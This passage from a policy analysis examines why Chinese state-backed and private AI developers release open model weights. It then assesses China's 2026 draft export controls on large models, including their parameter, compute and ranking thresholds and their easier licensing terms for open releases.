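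Schaefer may overstate how dependent they would become. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can switch to another model, and China cannot take the old one away. Dependence is stronger when a Chinese company also supplies the computers. In South Africa and other African countries, for instance, Huawei sells cloud services that include DeepSeek's models.

Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, which is itself an advantage for China. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 after the American government imposed export controls. A foreign company worried about losing access again could reduce the risk by keeping a Chinese model on its own servers.

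State-backed developers also have a commercial reason to release their weights. Asia Society found that Chinese firms planning to expand abroad often resist selling shares to the government, because state ownership can put off foreign customers. Such customers might refuse to send their data to a Chinese state laboratory's servers but accept a model they can run themselves.

Open release also suits Chinese diplomacy. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes how Beijing uses "open source" and "inclusive AI" to support its claim to a leading role in global AI governance. *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, presents China's open-weight models as an offer to developers in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, who can adapt them to local languages at low cost. A government that makes this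 offer would find it awkward to withhold every good model, though it could continue the offer with year-old models.

### Researchers and prices

Many AI researchers want other specialists to see and use their work. Meinhardt and colleagues report that open release helps researchers at Chinese laboratories gain credibility abroad. Webster adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed other start-ups how a release could help them attract investors and staff.

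The state has started to strengthen this incentive in its own institutions. The AI Plus opinions encourage universities and research institutes to consider open-source contributions, alongside measures such as publications, when they assess staff. This policy rewards researchers for releasing their work, whereas the secrecy rules protect the careers of those who cannot publish. The policy probably matters most at state-backed laboratories, which compete for staff with much richer companies.

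The argument about prices is more speculative. When a developer releases weights, any data-centre owner can offer the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. American companies need to charge more than that to pay for training. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) says that Chinese models offer 90 percent of an American model's capabilities at lower prices. Capability has no agreed unit, so the 90 percent figure is only a rough impression, but many customers do not need the best model.

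American companies have reacted. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the chip company Nvidia is expanding its family of open models and that the start-up Thinking Machines chose open weights for its first model. Webster mentions that Chinese leaders might welcome the damage to the American companies' business as a response to chip controls. The motive is plausible, but he gives no evidence that officials have asked any developer to release a model for that purpose.

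Low prices hurt Chinese companies too. According to Asia Society, text services earn little in China, so developers increasingly depend on foreign customers. Moonshot AI, a private start-up that makes the Kimi models, required the largest commercial users of Kimi K2 to credit the model. Caixin Global reports that the company has since placed new conditions on cloud companies. A state-backed laboratory could release its models without such conditions if the government kept paying its costs.

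### The shortage of computing power

A company must divide its chips between training its next model and running its current one for customers. American export controls make this harder for Chinese developers. In December 2026, Yan Junjie, founder of the private company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model only 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

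According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, because it could not serve them all. It still planned to release the weights later that month. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the magazine that the release would let Moonshot use computing power that other companies had already bought. American platforms such as Databricks could run the model on chips that Moonshot might be unable to buy.

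Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and needs 8,000 of them to serve its users, which leaves 2,000 for research. If outside companies serve three-quarters of those users instead, it needs only 2,000 chips for the rest and has 8,000 for research, four times as many. It also loses most of the income from the users who leave, so the arrangement works best for a developer with other funding.

Chan does not think the chip shortage fully explains why Chinese developers release weights, and the timing supports his view. Meta, which had plenty of chips, helped make open weights popular in 2023. Alibaba has released many models even though it has its own large cloud business.

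The shortage also gives the state a reason to support open software. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has developed FlagOS, an open-source system that lets programmers write software once and run it on different manufacturers' chips. Chi and Xu report that it works with 35 kinds of AI chip from 21 companies. FlagOS helps Chinese chip makers compete with Nvidia, whose software is one of the main reasons developers hesitate to switch.

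DeepSeek made a similar release on 1 December 2026, after the state fund had become a shareholder. It published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's figures suggest that a single chip can bring in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour even at off-peak prices. The release fits the state's aim of promoting Chinese chips, but DeepSeek had published similar software before it had a state shareholder.

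The chip shortage matters much less for a secret state-run project. It needs no chips to serve public customers, so it would gain nothing from outside companies running its model. It might even prefer to keep the model closed so that rivals could not use it to save their own chips.

### What Xi Jinping said in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he said countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Some listeners took this as a promise that China would keep releasing its best models.

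Webster disagrees. He notes that this was only the first of four points, and that in the second Xi called for AI to be "secure and controllable". Near the end, Xi also said that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Webster compares this with Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security is a condition for development. China's rules on generative AI likewise give development and security equal weight. In his reading, the government supports open models but also insists on control, and has not decided what to do when the two conflict.

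The phrase about open source also predates large language models. Webster traces it to the 2017 AI plan, where it referred to open-source software and the sharing of technology between industries. It now covers open weights as well, but it is broad enough to allow a policy that shares software and keeps the strongest models closed.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, reached a similar view in his line-by-line commentary, *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026). He notes that a Chinese policy statement from 2023 contained a very similar line. Open models are China's biggest selling point abroad, and Xi was speaking to the countries that might use them, so Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership was fully committed. He also points out that Xi introduced his conclusion with an old saying about wise people adapting to change.

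Kristy Loke, writing for Asia Society, sees a firmer commitment. She describes the speech as the result of a long development in Chinese policy, which began when American sanctions convinced leaders they needed both their own technology and continued links with foreign innovation. But she too distinguishes openness from releasing model weights. She thinks the form of future releases hardly matters, since China could also share knowledge, infrastructure and training. For example, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which China could provide without releasing any model.

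The speech can still affect what laboratories do. Sheehan explains that people throughout the Chinese system quote Xi to win regulatory disputes and research grants. The director of a state-backed laboratory who wants to release a model can now cite the line on open source, while a director worried about the penalties in the secrecy laws can cite the line on control. Because the speech can be used to support either choice, the record of releases is better evidence.

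### What state-backed developers have released

The table lists the main releases by date. It includes models that state-backed laboratories built with universities or private companies. The weights column refers to the largest version of each model.

| Model and date | State-backed developer | Parameters | Methods | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, April 2021 | Peng Cheng Laboratory, with Huawei | 207 billion | Detailed paper | Withheld; smaller versions released | Sources named |
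| Wu Dao 2.0, June 2021 | Beijing Academy of AI | 1.75 trillion | Papers on smaller models in the series | Withheld | Part of the text collection shared |
| GLM-130B, August 2022 | Beijing Academy of AI, with Tsinghua University and Zhipu | 130 billion | Paper | On application | Main sources named |
| InternLM, June 2023 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, with SenseTime | 104 billion | Report | Withheld; 7-billion version released | Described broadly |
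| LEO, November 2023 | Beijing Institute for General AI | 7 billion | Paper and code | Released | Released |
| Tong Tong, January 2024 | Beijing Institute for General AI | Not published | Public demonstrations | Withheld | Not published |
| Tele-FLM-1T, July 2024 | China Telecom and Beijing Academy of AI | 1 trillion | Paper | Released | Described broadly |
| TeleChat2-115B, September 2024 | China Telecom | 115 billion | Report in 2025 | Released | Described broadly |
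| PCL-Reasoner-V1, 2025 | Peng Cheng Laboratory | 32 billion | Training code | Released | Data for the last stage released |
| Intern-S1, July–August 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 241 billion | Report | Released | Described, with amounts |
| Emu3.5, October 2025 | Beijing Academy of AI | 34 billion | Paper | Released | Described |
| Intern-S1-Pro, February 2026 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 1 trillion | Detailed report | Released | Some datasets named |
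| Xing4.1-Preview, December 2026 | China Telecom | 285 billion | Chips and software described | Unclear | Unclear |

Wu Dao 2.0 is the most famous of these models and one of the hardest to judge. In June 2021, Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* reported that it had broken the record of 1.6 trillion parameters set by a Google model. But *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of separate models for language, images and combinations of the two. No paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

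The academy was more open about other parts of the project. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* reported at the time that its researchers had built an open-source system for training very large models. They also shared part of the project's collection of Chinese text. The academy's releases and publicity did not give outsiders the means to check its main claim.

PanGu-α came with a much fuller paper. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) give the size of every part of the model, explain how they cut 80 terabytes of raw material to 1.1 terabytes of text, and report removing documents that contained more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" ones. DeepSeek disclosed less about its data five years later. The PanGu-α team published the software for spreading training across many chips, but had not decided how to share the models. By 2023 the largest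 model was still not open source, according to *Psy-LLM* (2023), a paper on using such models in mental health services.

In early 2023, restricted access was common in China. Ding and Xiao tried to use the four large models or platforms that were available to the public. The developers of two of them, including the state-backed GLM-130B, asked applicants to describe their background and intended use. Ding and Xiao think these developers were probably worried about misuse.

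None of the four models in the table from before July 2023 had a largest version that anyone could freely download, but seven of the nine later models did. State support was strong throughout, so it cannot explain the change by itself. Meta's release of Llama in 2023 is a likelier cause. Many Chinese developers built their first chatbots on Llama, and open weights then became a normal way to compete.

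Even so, the state-backed laboratories followed the private sector towards openness, though they could have stayed closed. Fear of foreign restrictions may have encouraged them. Ding and Xiao cite an official 2021 video in which an expert from the Beijing academy warned that restrictions on access to language models from abroad could become a "technological blockade", and said the academy had a duty to release Chinese ones.

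### How close these models were to the frontier

PanGu-α had more parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had appeared eleven months earlier, but its developers trained it with about a fifth as much computing power. Ding and Xiao report that the developers stopped training after 40 billion tokens and suggest that a shortage of computing power limited the model's performance. Nobody outside the Beijing academy could properly compare the largest Wu Dao model with GPT-3.

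Tele-FLM-1T was mainly an experiment in turning a smaller model into a much larger one. The models from the Beijing Institute for General AI were not meant to compete with large language models. The Shanghai laboratory came closest to the frontier. *Intern-S1* (2025) places the laboratory's model among the best open models for general reasoning and reports that it was trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data.

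The report on its successor, *Intern-S1-Pro*, allows a more exact comparison. Kimi-K2.5 is useful here because it is also an open model with a trillion parameters but comes from a private firm, Moonshot. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were closed American models. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86.6 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
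| Olympiad mathematics (IMO-Answer-Bench) | 77.3 | 81.8 | 86.3 | 81.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 74.3 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 86.9 |
| Finding information and using tools (GAIA) | 77.4 | 79.9 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| Scientific tasks (SciReasoner) | 55.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 14.7 |

The state-backed model was close to the leaders in general knowledge and tool use, but well behind in programming, which is one of the most valuable uses of AI. Its huge lead on SciReasoner may overstate its scientific ability, because researchers at the Shanghai laboratory helped to create that test and trained the model on many specialised scientific tasks that other developers had less reason to train for. The laboratory also ran all the tests itself.

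Private Chinese companies have moved further ahead since then. In Moonshot's published tests, Kimi K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but lost to Claude Fable 5. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap between Chinese and American models at perhaps three to five months. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) described K3 as the fourth arguably frontier-level Chinese release in a month.

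China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview is a tenth of K3's size. Chi and Xu report that the company trained it entirely on 8,192 Huawei chips and livestreamed the training system for three days. This unusual form of disclosure was good publicity for Chinese chips, but it did not show how capable the model was or whether anyone would be able to download it.

### Whether state backing explains the openness

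The record does not show that state-backed laboratories release more than private companies do, which we would expect if state backing made developers more open. Meinhardt and colleagues compared four leading private model families from 2025: Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. All four developers released weights and code and published technical reports, in most cases within about two and a half weeks of launch. The Shanghai laboratory is about as open as they are.

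Private companies also made nearly all of the strongest open models. In a December 2025 ranking based on users' votes comparing answers, none of the top 25 open models came from a state-backed laboratory. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meituan and Z.ai made 23 of them. Developers can tune their models to do well in such rankings, and a scientific model like Intern-S1 has little chance in a general popularity test, but the gap is too large for these problems to explain fully.

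Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University and has both state and private investors. It has released its models openly under a very permissive licence. DeepSeek released R1 just as openly in January 2025, when it seems to have had little or no direct state support, so government money made no visible difference to how open the two companies were.

Commercial reasons explain the exceptions better. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but the company released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025 after free rivals became popular. Alibaba has released most of its Qwen models but kept some of its best, such as Qwen3-Max, on its own servers. Laboratory leaders told Asia Society that Alibaba's choice was a business decision and that they had felt no government pressure to withhold their own weights. ByteDance, which earns enough to pay for its own models, keeps its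 main ones closed and releases others.

The record is better evidence against the view that state backing always leads to secrecy. Intern-S1-Pro was the Shanghai laboratory's newest large model when the laboratory openly released it, and China Telecom has also released a trillion-parameter model.

However, secret models would be missing from the table. The Shanghai laboratory withheld its 104-billion-parameter model in 2023, and outsiders know this only because the laboratory published a report on the model. The release rate after mid-2023, seven models out of nine, therefore covers only models that developers chose to announce. The rate for all state-backed models could be much lower.

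State-backed researchers have also published training methods without releasing the model's weights. In April 2022 a team from Tsinghua University, the Beijing academy, Alibaba and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab published a paper on BaGuaLu, a system it had used to train a 14.5-trillion-parameter model on the Sunway supercomputer that China kept out of the speed rankings.

Developers can release a model's weights and still withhold much about how they trained it. The report on Intern-S1-Pro describes an early design that made a smaller test model more than 20 points worse, a kind of failure that companies often leave out. It also names five collections of captioned images that the laboratory used, but it does not list the scientific papers from which the laboratory took about 270 billion tokens of image descriptions, so nobody else could repeat the training exactly. James Landay, a computer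 scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that organisations should be careful with models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

Open release brings wide industrial use, foreign goodwill and low prices only if the model is capable and many people can afford to run it. Private companies already supply several such models, so if the government ran a frontier project, it could get most of these benefits from them and keep its own weights closed. It would have more reason to release its weights if private companies stopped publishing theirs.

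## The case that openness depends on rank and danger

Chinese developers gave away their strongest models while American companies still had better ones. Some observers think the state lets developers release weights as long as Chinese models trail the frontier or seem harmless, and will restrict releases once the models lead the world or could threaten China. This would explain why the same government kept its bomb programme secret but let DeepSeek release its models.

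A model's rank depends on what rivals have. Publishing the weights of the fourth-best model gives little to the three developers ahead, but publishing the weights of the best model would let every rival catch up at once. A model's danger depends much less on rivals. A Chinese model that can break into a power company's computers threatens Chinese companies even if an American model is better at it. The Chinese model may even be the greater threat in practice, if the American company screens its users and anyone can download the Chinese weights.

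The two kinds of restriction should also end at different times. One based on rank should end when a rival overtakes the model, whereas one based on danger should last until people have fixed the weaknesses that the model can exploit.

Until 2026 this view was almost impossible to test, because hardly any Chinese model met either condition. A government that would never restrict weights would have behaved the same way as one that was waiting for a better model before restricting them. During 2026 Chinese models came closer to the frontier, and officials put possible limits in writing.

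### How close Chinese models have come

Earlier estimates put Chinese models three to six months behind the leaders, but by October press accounts disagreed about whether a gap remained. *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (Saillofest, 2026) described the performance gap as closed in a chart title. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report published the next day, said that American restrictions on chip sales had so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies were narrowing the gap.

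Both accounts could be right, because a gap in test scores and a gap in time are different measures. Suppose the leading model scores 80 out of 100 in January, 90 in April and 92 in July, and a rival scores 90 in July. Many people would call that two-point gap a tie, but the rival is three months behind. Scores also bunch near the top of an easy test, so the same two models might be far apart on a harder one.

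The gap also varies by task, as Intern-S1-Pro's weaker programming scores showed. For finding and exploiting software flaws, the ability that most worries security officials, the lag may be longer than the usual estimates. Tang Jie said China would match Mythos, Anthropic's April model, by the end of the year. If he was right, the lag was up to eight months.

On the public evidence, no Chinese model has clearly led the world in general ability. The events of 2026 can therefore show what officials do as Chinese models approach the frontier, but not what they would do with a model well ahead of the rest.

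### A proposal from lawyers and talks with companies

In May 2026, a journal of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, published a roundtable in which legal scholars proposed treating open-source AI models in tiers according to how powerful they are. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

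The top tier is almost exactly what the conditional view predicts. But Gradient Flow calls the proposal unofficial, and a court's journal does not make export policy. The roundtable shows that a domestic-only tier was acceptable enough for an official journal to print, but it does not show that ministers wanted one.

By June, according to Gradient Flow, the commerce ministry was leading closed-door talks, which also involved the NDRC, about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, whether open or closed. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials had consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the possible restrictions covered models the companies had not yet released.

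TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that the measures might be in the next revision of the export catalogue. People in the industry had reportedly warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls. The companies had good reason to object, since many rely on foreign customers.

That same month, laboratory leaders told Asia Society that they felt no government pressure. Their account and the Reuters report could both be accurate, because officials can ask a company about a possible rule without telling it to change anything, and these leaders may not have taken part in the talks. Asia Society still concluded that the consensus in favour of open weights might be less durable than the laboratories believed.

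Kimi K3 probably did not cause the change in policy, although several articles discussed the two together. Moonshot presented the model in July, after the roundtable and the start of the talks. Mythos is a more likely cause, because it appeared in April and AsiaOne reports that its potential for cyberattacks worried Chinese officials. If Mythos was the cause, fear of misuse was a stronger motive than pride in a Chinese lead. However, the talks began in the same month that the American government restricted Anthropic's models, so officials may partly have been responding to those restrictions.

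### What the October draft would control

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the export catalogue that would add 40 technologies (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and fall under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern biomedicine and solar power.

A company that wants to export a technology on the catalogue's restricted list normally applies to the government before it negotiates with a foreign buyer. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether serious talks may begin. Once the company has signed a contract, they have another 15 working days to decide on the licence. This procedure suits the sale of an industrial process to one customer but fits an open release badly, because the developer does not sign a contract with each person who downloads the file.

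The draft would put 14 of the 40 technologies on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. The AI entries on the prohibited list mostly concern danger and state secrets:

- technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and keep changing it, according to the commerce ministry's published answers to journalists (2026)
- core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)
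- agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work, also according to Global Times.

AI that helps people find weaknesses in software would be restricted rather than prohibited. The distinction is sensible in principle, because defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them, while self-changing malicious code has few legitimate uses. It will be harder to apply to a general model, which may find a flaw, write code to exploit it or help repair it, depending on what the user asks.

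The draft would restrict any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) highlights the ranking test in its headline.

The ranking test is the clearest official support for the view that openness depends on a model's rank. Officials proposed to control models based on how they compare with others, rather than on their abilities alone. The ministry also promised journalists that it would remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, so a restriction would last only while the technology was advanced.

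China has used the catalogue this way in other industries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation of the July 2025 version, notes that officials had just added several techniques for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET sees the additions as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in these techniques. The solar techniques in the new draft fit this pattern.

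But publishing a model's weights gives competitors more than selling them a battery does. A foreign customer can buy a Chinese battery without learning how to make one, and the ministry says the controls generally don't cover products made with the controlled technologies. An online chatbot is similar, since users get only its answers. Weights are harder to classify, because they are a product that customers can use directly, but they also let competitors build on years of work.

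### Easier terms for open release

The draft addresses this problem by treating each form of access separately. The next table shows what would happen to a model on the restricted list, according to the ministry's answers.

| How people abroad would get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app, online software or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version that runs on a local device | Outside the controls |
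| Installed on computers abroad | Controlled as an export |
| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| As a new open-source release | Controlled, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| From weights or papers that are already public | Exempt |

The ministry says automatic licences would let companies export almost as soon as they file. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese financial magazine 财新网, reported both the limit of 2 trillion parameters and these easier terms.

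This is a serious problem for the simple form of the conditional view. The draft identifies the strongest models, as the view predicts, but then lets companies publish them on easier terms than they could sell them privately. A Chinese company that wanted to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's computers would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. If the company instead released the weights to everyone under an automatic licence, the bank could install the model without a licence.

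A government that mainly wanted to deny rivals the best Chinese models would not write such a rule. The drafters seem to have worried more about private transfers, in which a foreign company might acquire methods, ownership or engineering help along with the weights. They may also have accepted that Chinese open models bring diplomatic and commercial benefits. The ministry presents the automatic licences as support for open source, in line with Xi's speech in July.

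The draft could still lead to much tighter control. Officials would only need to replace automatic licences with ordinary ones for some models, without changing the three tests or arguing about whether weights count as technology. The procedure for refusing a release would already exist. Officials could also delay approvals that are meant to be automatic. Because models become outdated quickly, leaving an application unanswered for three months would stop a release as effectively as refusing it.

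China would not treat all foreign countries the same. The ministry promised more help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, for purposes such as training and shared technology. This new body, based in Shanghai, has 29 founding signatories, according to Asia Society. None is a major Western democracy. The promised help would let China share a model with friendly governments without publishing it. The model's weights would probably leak in time if 29 governments had them, but documents and technical help might not.

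### Three models and the three tests

DeepSeek-V4 Pro would fall below two of the limits, with 1.6 trillion parameters and about a tenth of the training compute limit. Whether it is in the global top ten depends on which ranking is used. The draft would not affect the version DeepSeek published in April, because it exempts technology that is already public.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would be restricted regardless of its rank or training compute. The exemption would cover anything Moonshot had already published. A successor of the same size would need a licence under the draft, though an open release could get one automatically.

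K3 also shows how differently the tests for size and compute treat the same model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V4 Pro, about 3 percent, and that Moonshot trained it on the same 33 trillion tokens. About 86 billion parameters would then be active at a time, and the main training run would take:

6 × 86 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

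That is only a sixth of the limit. Chinese developers favour designs with many parameters but few active ones, partly because these save computing power. Such models will usually reach the parameter limit long before the compute limit. A developer could also easily avoid the parameter limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, probably with little loss of performance.

Intern-S1-Pro, the strongest release so far from a state-backed laboratory, is already public and has half as many parameters as the limit. It would probably not rank in the global top ten for general ability, though it might in a ranking of scientific models. It would therefore probably have been left off the restricted list even if the draft had applied in February.

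The ranking test is the hardest to avoid and to apply. If a ranking listed every version of every model, a few American companies could fill all ten places and no Chinese model would qualify. If it listed only each developer's best model, several Chinese companies might qualify at once. A model's rank can also change between the day a company applies and the day it releases the weights, even if the company did nothing to cause the change.

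The fixed limits will cover more models as developers grow. A company that now trains at 10²⁵ FLOP and quadruples its training compute each year will reach 10²⁶ in about twenty months. Unless officials raise the limits, a test meant for exceptional models could cover fairly ordinary ones. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies, which would prevent this, but it has given no timetable.

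The hidden state project in the earlier example, with its 36,000 chips, would just reach the 10²⁶ limit. But the catalogue controls exports, so a project that gave nothing to anyone abroad would need no licence and leave no record in the system.

### Registration and the first two companies

The draft has no legal force, but Announcement No. 48 introduced a registration requirement that took effect on publication. A company must register before it exports any of the listed technologies, and this applies to exports it had started but not finished by 16 October. The requirement covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad, and cases in which a foreign party gains ownership or control of Chinese technology. The ministry can add other situations.

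Companies decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. They then fill in a form with details of the exporter and the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its use, and the expected price. An open release has no single recipient or destination, and usually no price, so officials learn from the form that a release is coming but little that would help them judge the risk of publishing the weights.

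DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies publicly known to have gone through the process. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that both had registered and completed open releases and licensing abroad, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some it had yet to release.

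The second detail shows that the government now has advance notice of at least some open releases. If registration continues, a later release will be better evidence than the early 2026 releases that the government knew about the model and chose not to stop it.

Some headlines overstated the rules. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the registrations as state approval, but companies are only asked to submit information. The announcement describes no examination of the model and no decision to approve or refuse it. Officials may well still have looked closely at the two companies, since both are prominent and a state fund owns shares in DeepSeek.

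The CCTV-linked account used the cases to reassure people. It said AI companies could carry on with their commercial work "as usual" (translation in Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). It also argued that the ministry had given more detail about what it would leave alone than about what it would control, which is a fair description of the ministry's answers on AI.

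An unnamed start-up founder told 财联社 that smaller companies used to have to guess what the rules allowed, which made many of them cautious abroad. The founder expected other open-source developers to follow the two companies. If the founder's account is typical, clearer rules could increase the number of open releases even though they add paperwork. An unnamed brokerage analyst also thought foreign customers would trust Chinese models more.

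These two registrations are still weak evidence of how officials would treat a difficult case. State media had good reason to publicise a quick success but none to report that a company had withdrawn its application or delayed a model after a telephone call. It is also unclear whether either registered model was dangerous or near the top of the rankings.

DeepSeek kept publishing software during this period. 第一财经 lists a release of DeepInfer on 20 October, before the December release for Huawei's chips. Releases of software and weights after 16 October are better evidence than the reassurances, because they show what companies can do while the requirement is in force.

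The public consultation closed on 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have been published by early December, so the tests for large models were still proposals, although companies still had to register. The final version could drop a test, change a limit or narrow the automatic licences.

### Closing the door, keeping a hand on it, or tidying up

On the day of the announcement, Saillofest asked whether it meant the end of large Chinese open-source models, a reasonable question after the July reports. But the October draft is much milder than the restrictions officials had reportedly discussed, which concerned foreign access to the most advanced models in general. It does not restrict online access, exempts everything already published and offers new open releases a fast route. It keeps the domestic-only tier from the roundtable only for particular uses and kinds of data.

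The companies may have caused some of this change. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before it published the draft, and their warnings about foreign business would have been hard to ignore. Or the July reports may have described the most extreme option on a long list. Either way, officials considered limiting the best models and then proposed something weaker, at a time when Chinese models were closer to the frontier than ever. The simple conditional view would have predicted stricter limits as Chinese models approached the frontier.

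Officials describe the draft as routine. The ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports its statement that the revision is not aimed at any country. Analysts quoted by Global Times add that the list needs regular updates because China, which once mainly imported technology, now exports it too. The draft also covers solar power and biomedicine, which supports this account, since a measure aimed only at AI would not need them.

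State media descriptions of the draft varied, however. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) called it a "clear signal" of China's resolve to protect national security and core technologies, which suggests it was more than routine paperwork.

An earlier revision also shows that a routine procedure can serve an urgent purpose. In August 2020, weeks after the American government ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted list. TikTok's algorithm clearly fitted the description, so the change gave Chinese officials a say in any sale. The ministry could call that revision routine too because it followed the ordinary procedure, but its timing and the choice of technology were unusual.

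The registration requirement is the strongest reason to doubt that the 2026 revision was meant only to update the list. Officials could have waited for the consultation to end if that were their only aim, but they wanted information before they settled the rules, so they required companies to report exports at once, including unfinished ones. The ministry says it wants to learn how much demand there is for such exports, improve its management and prevent risks.

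The draft also has a close American precedent. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while exempting published weights. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. China's ministry says it drew on international practice. If that included the American rule, the draft's easy terms for open release may partly reflect how hard it is for any government to license something that anyone can download.

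So far, officials are best described as keeping the option to restrict open releases. They have defined which models matter, arranged to be notified of releases and prepared a licence that they can make stricter later, but they have not yet publicly stopped a company from releasing weights because its model was too capable. Gradient Flow reached a similar conclusion before the draft appeared, when it expected Chinese open models to survive but advised readers to stop taking future releases for granted.

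The evidence that openness depends on danger is stronger than the evidence that it depends on rank. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code, but a model that entered the global top ten could still receive an automatic licence for open release. A Chinese model that matched Mythos would be a much better test, because it would combine high rank with an obvious danger. If officials let its developer publish the full weights, that would be strong evidence against the conditional view. If they allowed only an online version or a weakened one, that would strongly support the view, though a company might make the same choice for profit or out of caution.

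For a state-led effort, the source of the training data and the purpose of the system could matter more than rank. Under the draft, a state-backed laboratory that trained a leading model on public web pages and scientific papers could publish it with an automatic licence. If a ministry supplied key sensitive data for a model, the prohibited list would cover its core technology even if the model ranked fiftieth in the world. A state-run project would be more likely than a private company to have such data and to build agents for the army or central government.

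## How rivalry between states changes what is disclosed

China's draft export catalogue is one of several recent attempts by Beijing and Washington to control what foreigners can learn from their AI developers. But rivalry can also make a government more open. A country that is behind may give models away to win users from the leader, while the leader may want its rival to know that it is ahead. Research on openness in AI and on secret weapons helps explain which kinds of disclosure each pressure favours.

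### How sharing methods narrows a lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more of their work. He treats code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately because a developer can be open about some and not others.

His argument about competition mainly concerns code and science. Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ only in the other two, so more developers get close to the leader and its margin shrinks. A leader with a small margin risks losing first place if it pauses, for instance to make its system safer.

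A leader might be twelve months ahead, six because of better methods and six because it has more chips. If it publishes its methods and the rival needs a month to apply them, the lead falls to seven months. Bostrom wrote before developers began releasing the weights of large language models. If the leader publishes its weights, a rival with enough chips to run the model closes the whole gap in a day, including the part that came from the leader's larger training runs. But the rival would not learn from the weights how to build the next model, so the gap could soon open again.

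Bostrom's argument implies that publishing methods can put China at a disadvantage. Computing power matters more when everyone knows the methods, and American companies have much more of it. A Chinese developer that publishes a way to train a good model on few chips also helps competitors that can use it with many more.

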